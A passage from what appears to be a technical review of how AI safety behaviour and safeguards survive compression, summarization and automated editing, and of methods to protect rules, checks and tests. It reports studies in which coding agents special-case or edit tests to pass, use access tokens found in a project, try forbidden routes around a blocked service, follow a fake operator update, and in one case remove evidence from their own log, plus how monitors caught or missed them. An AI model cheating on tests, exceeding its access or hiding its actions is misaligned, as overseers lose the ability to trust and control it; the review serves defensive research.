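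Models also differ in where their refusals are vulnerable. Xu and colleagues rounded the cache to 3 bits one layer at a time. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 68.8% of its refusals when a single layer was rounded. In Yi-1.5-9B, rounding any one of 33 of the 48 layers removed more than 10% of refusals. Protecting a few layers can therefore work well for Qwen but probably not for Yi.

Spreading refusal across more of a model may also make the remaining losses harder to repair. Mistral-7B has more sensitive layers than Qwen and lost far fewer refusals at 4 bits, but the best fix recovered only 52% of its lost refusals, compared with 98% for Qwen, though two models can't establish a general tradeoff. After the training in *Addition by Subtraction*, the old and new neurons may act as overlapping safeguards, so compression could remove one set while the other masks the loss (a masked deletion).

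Both approaches depend on finding the right parts. *Tripwire* (2026) argues that existing methods don't limit how many neurons they select by mistake, and don't separate neurons specific to safety from those the model needs for everything it does. If a method picks the wrong neurons, protecting them leaves less room for useful ones, and disabling them during training can damage the model's general ability.

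### What the tests covered

A fix can look good because it makes the model refuse everything, or because the test resembles the data used to build the fix. The studies differ in how well they rule out these two possibilities.

| Method | Over-refusal | Harm beyond the data used to build it | Largest model with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated pruning (Patel and colleagues) | Only indirectly, through accuracy | New prompts from the same collection | 14 billion weights |
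| Quantization loss (Wee and colleagues) | Not in the main results | Yes, since calibration used no harmful prompts | 13 billion |
| *Q-resafe* | No | One benchmark, which also supplied some of the training examples | 7 billion |
| SafeStart | Yes | Yes, 889 new requests and several jailbreaks | About 17 billion in the main results |
| Cache fixes (Xu and colleagues) | Measured for the damage, but not for the fixes in the main results | New requests and one new model family | 72 billion |
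| *Addition by Subtraction* | Yes, on 100 harmless prompts | Yes, attacks and rewordings absent from training | 8 billion |

*Addition by Subtraction* reports that refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 1% and 4%. This is weaker evidence against over-refusal than it looks, because the test prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words (such as how to "kill" a Python program), and the researchers had used 150 other prompts from the same set in training.

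The lack of tests with harmless prompts matters most for the quantization loss, because its formula can reward extra refusals. The *Q-resafe* repair should be less likely to add refusals because it copies the original model's replies, but only such a test could confirm that.

### Comparing every copy with its original

Even with a good method, developers need to test each compressed copy, because its size and general quality don't predict its refusals. In Kaya's tests of Qwen2.5-3B, the MXFP4 format used the fewest bits of the four 4-bit formats and did the most damage to predictions of ordinary text, but it barely changed harmful answers (−0.7 points). A mix of 4-bit and 6-bit weights did less damage to those predictions but raised harmful answers by 8.0 points.

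In Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama-3.2-3B, the 4-bit copy stopped complying with 54 of the 400 prompts and started complying with 13. A simple check of such an imbalance divides the difference by the square root of the total:

z = (54 − 13) ÷ √(54 + 13) ≈ 5.0

If rounding had no overall effect, a value above about 2 or below about -2 would appear about one time in 20. The 8-bit copy's compliance fell by only 1.3 points.

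Developers should confirm a result on new prompts. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit compression seemed to increase Qwen3-4B's compliance about as much as it reduced Llama's. On the next 400 prompts, the increase shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

Safety testing of a compressed model also needs more than one kind of prompt, since each of Kaya's two significant shifts appeared in only one of the two tests. Such testing can take little compute for small models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that generating and judging replies to 1,416 requests takes minutes on a single GPU.

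### An index that picks copies for direct tests

A developer with dozens of compressed copies of a model may want to know which ones to test first. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that their measure of internal danger recognition could compare many kinds of altered models. Kadadekar built an index from the wording of refusals because internal measurements had proved unreliable. In copies that refused less, the refusals also tended to lose their standard opening, begin in more varied ways, and run longer.

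The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings, and the average length of a refusal. For each feature, Kadadekar measured how far the copy had moved from its baseline, in either direction, and rescaled the changes so that the smallest in the collection became 0 and the largest became 1. The index is a weighted average:

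index = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is a rescaled change, and its weight w is larger the more strongly that feature was correlated with lost refusals. A copy that scores below 0.10 counts as low risk, and one that scores 0.40 or above counts as high risk.

Of 45 copies, 23 scored below 0.10 on the index, which put them in the low-risk group. The other 22 included all ten dangerous copies, counting the near case. With a low-risk group of about the same size, the rate of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten, and the change in the refusal rate caught eight. Because there were only ten dangerous copies, the index's true detection rate could be as low as about 72%. Developers also still have to send harmful requests to each copy, because they need its refusals to compute the index.

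A developer can't simply reuse the cutoffs on another collection, because the scale depends on the copies in it. Suppose a copy's four features each changed by 12% of the largest change in the collection, and the smallest change was zero. Its index is 0.12, so it goes to direct testing. If the developer then adds a copy whose features changed twice as much as the previous maximum, the unchanged first copy's index falls to 0.06, which counts as low risk.

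Kadadekar also chose the features, weights and cutoffs using the same 45 copies. To check for overfitting, Kadadekar removed one copy at a time, recalculated the weights and scales from the other 44, and scored the removed copy. All ten dangerous copies still fell outside the low-risk group, but the check kept the same features and cutoffs, and the 44 usually included other copies of the same model. Because a different model family may phrase its refusals differently, Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index on a small set of matched tests before using it on another family. Kadadekar also warns that a low score doesn't certify a copy as safe.

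## Marking and guarding rules, checks and tests

People can mark a written rule, a check in code or a test as something that must stay, unlike the weights behind a refusal, which can't easily be identified. C's `volatile` keyword is one such mark, and the language standard requires compilers to respect it. No standard requires the same of an AI agent that edits code or a model that summarizes a history, so other kinds of marks have to be enforced another way.

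A mark can show the optimizer that a part matters, as a comment does. It can also make an acceptance gate reject any change that removes the part, or put the part where the optimizer can't change it. The same mark can work differently on different optimizers. For example, if a harness copies a rule into every summary, the summarizer can't remove it, but the agent that reads the summary can still disobey it.

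### Comments and rules files

A comment such as "keep this: it blocks accounts that have lost access" records what the line is for, which is the hardest fact for an editor to recover from the code. Developers also collect standing rules for coding agents in a file in the project's top-level directory, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`.

The effect of a rules file depends on how each agent interprets it. The 278-word file in Dhuri's November 2026 study included a rule to require a unique key with each request that a client might retry, such as a payment, so that the program could recognize a repeat and not charge twice. Another rule was to implement exactly what each task asked. Where the two conflicted, three of the four agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI, in the misunderstanding described earlier, required the key on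 routes that the tasks hadn't named. The hidden tests never sent a key, so its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

Dhuri also tested whether the rules file kept three of the agents from taking forbidden actions. In one setup, a web service refused a request, and the project's documents described an older address that would accept it, with a note not to use it. Other setups included a destructive shortcut or a planted instruction to send an access token elsewhere. A filter in front of the service blocked the forbidden requests. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and in 2 of 45 runs with it, too few to show whether the file had an effect. Because of a script error, Dhuri never ran these two conditions without the filter, so nobody knows how often the requests would have succeeded.

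The clearest hint of an effect came from OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In the setup with the destructive shortcut, it used an access token found in the project in all five runs without the rules file. When the file prohibited this, it tried to use the token in one of five runs, and the filter stopped it.

A single sentence in the prompt can greatly reduce cheating on tests if it addresses the behavior directly. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 puzzles, each with one wrong expected value in its tests. The model passed 22, each time by fitting its code to the test. Telling it not to special-case tests reduced this to 1. Telling it that a person would review the work reduced the number to 6, and telling it that an AI would do so reduced it to 8. Saying only that the session was recorded also reduced it to 6. The model solved the unaltered puzzles as often as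 before. Ozer and Nti told the same model to follow the specification and saw no cheating in 120 attempts on different tasks.

Informing the optimizer costs little. Dhuri's file added about 3 cents to a series of three tasks that cost 78 cents with Claude Code. But the instruction only makes a violation less likely, and it can't stop an optimizer that ignores or misreads the mark.

### Anchors that a gate enforces

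For *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen and colleagues built a system that finds security-related code, marks it, and rejects revisions that remove it. They call each mark a semantic anchor. The system finds code to mark in several ways:

- By name, it finds functions such as `validate_user_input`, whose names begin with "validate", "sanitize" or "auth", and records their inputs and outputs.
- By pattern, it finds lines that often belong to a defense, such as one that raises a permission error or a database query with placeholders.
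- By data flow, it starts at a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, and traces the calls back to where user input enters. It marks a function on that path if the function contains a condition or can raise an error, and if its inputs are linked to those of the sensitive operation.

Tracing data flow can find a guard named `isSafePath`, which the search by name would miss. A library adds general requirements for each type of program, such as using placeholders in every database query.

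Each anchor has one of four priority levels. The gate rejects a revision at once if it loses a critical anchor, sends it back for another attempt if it loses a high-priority one, and only gives a warning if it loses a lower one. Anchors in the two higher levels never expire. Those in the two lower levels expire after 10 or 5 rounds, but the count restarts if the marked code is still there.

An agent that needs to restructure protected code can ask to migrate an anchor. The gate then checks that the new code meets the same security requirements, covers the same cases and still works with the code that calls it. A critical anchor also needs either evidence that the old and new versions are equivalent or an extra security review.

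The system lowers an anchor's priority if revisions repeatedly violate it and the gate eventually accepts them. This weakens anchors that block good changes, but an optimizer that keeps trying to delete the same check might weaken a needed anchor in the same way.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately. The first column of figures shows how many series of revisions ended with more serious vulnerabilities, according to a scanner.

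| Protection | More serious vulnerabilities | Revisions rejected | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Anchors as guidance only | 2.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Gate without anchors | 0% | 41.7% | 72.4% |
| Anchors and gate | 0% | 52.1% | 66.2% |
| Anchors, gate and lessons from rejected revisions | 0% | 38.9% | 77.1% |

Without a gate, the anchors only gave the model information, and some of the losses remained. The gate rejects any revision in which the scanner finds a new vulnerability, and the table counts the same scanner's findings, so the gate's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The full system also did not complete about 23% of the tasks.

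The scanner can miss a deleted check, so it can't show whether anchors work. The language model's count of hidden problems is more relevant. That count drops from 12 of 96 chains with tests and scanning to 2 with the full system, a closer comparison than the one the paper emphasizes, between scanning alone and the full system. Anchors probably account for much of the drop, but the full system also limits the size of each revision and learns from rejected ones.

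An anchor that records only a function's name, inputs and outputs would still match if a model emptied the function.

### Testing what a safeguard does

Kumar, Talreja and Jha (2026) address that weakness with semantic floors. According to So and colleagues, the method checks whether an edited safety gate still behaves like a reference version, not only whether it is present. An emptied validation function would fail the check if it accepted an input that the original rejects.

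The comparison needs inputs that trigger the safeguard. Mutation testing shows whether a project's tests include such inputs. It breaks the program in one place at a time and reruns the tests, as Hill did with the 112 statements that reject bad input. Used as a gate, it would require that removing any marked safeguard makes at least one test fail.

If a test suite runs for two minutes, checking 112 safeguards one at a time takes nearly four hours, so a project might do it overnight instead of after every edit. People also have to interpret the results, because some undetected changes make no difference to what the program does. If a second safeguard blocks the same harm, someone has to disable it before the tests can show whether the first one works.

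### A gate that removes one safeguard at a time

So and colleagues applied mutation testing to an agent's written rules. When a proposed edit changes safety text, their gate removes each remaining safeguard in turn and runs the agent on 30 tasks that invite harm. It accepts the edit only if the harm rate stays within 5% after each removal. In the earlier example with safeguards A and B, the gate would reject deleting B, because losing A as well would raise the harm rate to 40%.

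In AppWorld, none of six harnesses ended up unprotected, and they solved about as many ordinary tasks as the harnesses from the simple gate. When Qwen3-30B took over, the six harnesses led to misuse in 4% of runs, compared with 21% for the large audit described earlier, which used a similar number of runs.

A semantic floor would let masked deletions through, because the harness still behaves safely after them. So and colleagues projected this method's results from their measurements rather than running it. A gate that only required each new harness to stay safe never left a harness unprotected. But after 64 rounds, its harnesses had a margin of 1 and a projected misuse rate of 34% under Qwen3-30B, compared with 16% for the gate that removes safeguards.

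The protection can reduce task success. In OpsSim with only three steps, the gate kept all six harnesses protected by keeping three of the four rules, but these rules use up steps that the agents need. The harnesses completed about 65% of ordinary requests. Those from the simple gate completed all of them, but five of the six ended up unprotected.

The gate also makes mistakes. It lets a safeguard set pass if at most one of the 30 runs ends in harm. If the true harm rate is 10%, twice the limit, the chance of passing is

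0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.18

In AppWorld, the gate made 22 decisions, and in 4 of them it accepted a deletion that larger samples showed it should have rejected. The gate also tests whole rules, not their wording. When a model rewrote the rules freely, all three harnesses ended up with a weaker version of the rule about matching credentials.

### Keeping rules out of the optimizer's reach

Nobody needs to check every proposed change if the optimizer can't alter or delete the rule. Chen, who measured how often agents break rules after compaction, proposes Constraint Pinning. The harness copies the rules into a separate store and puts them back word for word after each compaction. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. With pinning, violations fell from 30% to zero across all seven models. Agents also completed 99% of the actions that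 the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history.

Pinning stops the summarizer from deleting a rule, but it doesn't force the agent to obey it. Chen added a fake operator update to the recent history, stating that the pinned rules had been replaced. Violations rose from 0% to 17%. Telling the model in a note that only the operator could change the pinned rules lowered the rate to 10%. The text was still the model's only evidence of who had written the update, so Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel that nobody can imitate by adding text.

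The harness also has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues, who re-created the case of the deleted email, had a small model read each user message and add any constraint to a list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, while the summaries alone kept 1% to 12%. On questions about what the agent should do next, correct answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Reading a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds. The method reads only what users write, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a company document, and neither method can keep an expectation that nobody stated.

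For the key-value cache, Chen, Geh and colleagues kept a whitelist of tokens that eviction methods couldn't delete. They chose these tokens by hand from the rule against revealing instructions, and the methods deleted other tokens instead to keep the cache the same size. They measured the benefit by averaging the gain in following the other instruction and the drop in revealed text, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit was 0.20 with Llama3 and 0.17 with Qwen2.5 for a method that keeps the first and most recent tokens, but only 0.001 and 0.08 for a method that already deleted tokens evenly.

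The whitelist stopped working when the researchers deleted more than 70% of the cache, because the protected tokens no longer fit in what was left. Evicting tokens at the same rate from each instruction helped the first method about as much as the whitelist did, and nobody had to choose which tokens to protect, though someone still has to tell the system where each instruction begins and ends.

### Frozen text and the text around it

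So and colleagues also froze the safety rules in a harness while DeepSeek rewrote the rest to make it cheaper. After each rewrite, the harness restored the rules' previous wording. All four final harnesses kept the original rules. The share of ordinary tasks they solved rose from 40% to 72.5%, the best result of any gate in these tests. The misuse rate was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9% with Qwen3-30B.

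Freezing a rule can also reduce task success less than testing every removal does. In OpsSim with three steps, the researchers froze only the rule about asking the owner before deleting. All six harnesses stayed protected, and task success fell by 0.05 instead of 0.35. But the researchers already knew from their measurements that this rule was enough on its own for DeepSeek.

A frozen rule can lose its effect when the text around it changes. In one of the four AppWorld harnesses, a tip added outside the frozen text advised against "extra profile/account checks", contradicting a frozen rule to check the account after logging in. The rewritten notes in the GEPA runs described earlier had a similar effect. Developers who freeze rules therefore still have to test what the agent does.

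### Tests and records that the agent can't edit

Making the tests read-only stops a model from tampering with them but not from writing code fitted to them, so how much this helps depends on how the model cheats. Ghosh's agents could edit the tests, but all 55 cheats by three Claude models relied on fitted code, so read-only tests would have stopped none of them. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3 on similar impossible tasks. Of these two models' 49 cheating runs, 16 involved changes to the tests and 33 involved fitted code.

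Separate grading catches fitted code as well. After the agent's container (the isolated environment it works in) has stopped, Ghosh's system copies the finished program and runs hidden tests on it in a new container. Code written to match a wrong expected value fails a hidden test that has the right one. The correct tests already existed in this benchmark, but in an ordinary project someone has to write and maintain them.

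An agent that controls its own log can remove evidence, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Ghosh's system records and signs every tool call outside the agent's container. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting the agent's transcript hid two calls from a simple keyword check, but the signed record still contained them. Sonnet never altered its transcript in 40 trial runs, so the demonstration shows only that such tampering is possible.

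Finding the cheating in a complete record depends on how the record is checked. Fixed rules that searched Ghosh's record caught 27 of the 55 cheats, while a language model that read it caught all 55. The same model caught all 55 from the agents' final reports alone, because every agent admitted the special case when asked for a report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of 52 cases.

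Bobadilla and colleagues built a harness that refuses to run a shell command unless the agent first states the command's purpose. The harness then compares that purpose with the files that changed and records the results in a journal that the agent can't edit. The journal exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs, all because the agents disclosed what they were doing in their stated reasons. The comparison with changed files contradicted the agent in only 3 of them. The method would be less useful with a model that lies about its reasons.

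A filter can also block a harmful action directly. Dhuri's filter used a fixed list instead of a language model, and it blocked all 11 forbidden requests that agents sent, including seven in a single run. It protects only against requests that someone can list in advance.

### Missing marks, stale marks and new models

All of these marks work only if someone or something recognizes the safeguard first. Nobody would have marked the unconnected cell in Thompson's circuit, for example. Searching by data flow finds some unmarked checks, but a gate that removes safeguards one at a time can only remove those on its list. Testing for the harm itself doesn't require knowing which part prevents it. A hidden test that tries to delete another person's file can reveal the loss of an unmarked check, unless another safeguard still blocks the deletion.

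A mark can also stay in place after the reason for it is gone. A read-only test with a wrong expected value blocks a correct repair, and an anchor on an outdated permission check blocks its replacement. Automatic expiry doesn't solve this, because a rule's age doesn't show whether anyone still needs it. The harness in *EPISTEME* flags every change to a protected file but lets the change go ahead, since the agent may be correcting a mistake. That works if a person reads the flags before the change takes effect. For safeguards against serious harm, it is safer to block the change until a person approves it. In both cases, the person can decide faster if the mark gives the reason for the safeguard and the name of someone to ask.

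Changing the model affects marks written as text much more than marks enforced by code, because models can interpret the same text differently. A filter that blocks a forbidden request does so whichever model sends it. So and colleagues also ran their gate's checks with Qwen3-30B instead of DeepSeek. The gate then accepted no deletions, and the final harnesses led to no misuse under either model. A developer who expects to switch models could test with the weakest one likely to be used, but may have to give up most simplifications of the rules.

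### Protecting one permission check

Suppose a company has an agent that manages shared files. It deletes them with a tool that another agent, a coding agent, maintains. The tool checks who owns a file, and a test confirms that the check works:

```python
def delete_file(user, file):
    if file.owner != user:
        raise PermissionError
    storage.delete(file)

def test_other_users_file_remains():
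    file = storage.create(owner="ana")
    try:
        delete_file("ben", file)
    except PermissionError:
        pass
    assert storage.exists(file)
```

The company can protect the check in five steps.

1. State the property as an outcome: users can delete only their own files. This wording doesn't mention the function, so it remains valid if someone moves the check elsewhere.
2. Write a test that attempts the forbidden action and looks at the result. The test above accepts a permission error but doesn't require one. It requires only that Ana's file still exists. Add a second test in which Ana deletes her own file, because a tool that refuses every request would pass the first.
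3. Remove the check and run the first test, which should now fail. If it passes, either the test is faulty or the storage system has its own permission check. In the latter case, test each check with the other one disabled. Otherwise the coding agent could delete one of them without failing a test.
4. Keep both tests where the coding agent can't change them, and run them on a copy of its finished work. Tell the agent the property from step 1, so that it knows the requirement without seeing the tests. If the policy changes, perhaps to let administrators delete any file, a person updates the tests.
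5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 whenever the company changes the coding agent's model. When it changes the model of the agent that manages files, ask that agent, as Ben, to delete one of Ana's files, and check whether the file remains.

The last test needs many runs, because an agent can behave differently each time. If a new model deleted Ana's file in 5% of runs, 60 runs would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing the problem. The new model might also delete the file with a shell command instead of `delete_file`, and the check in that tool can't stop this. The company would then need to move the check into the storage system, so that it applies to both routes.
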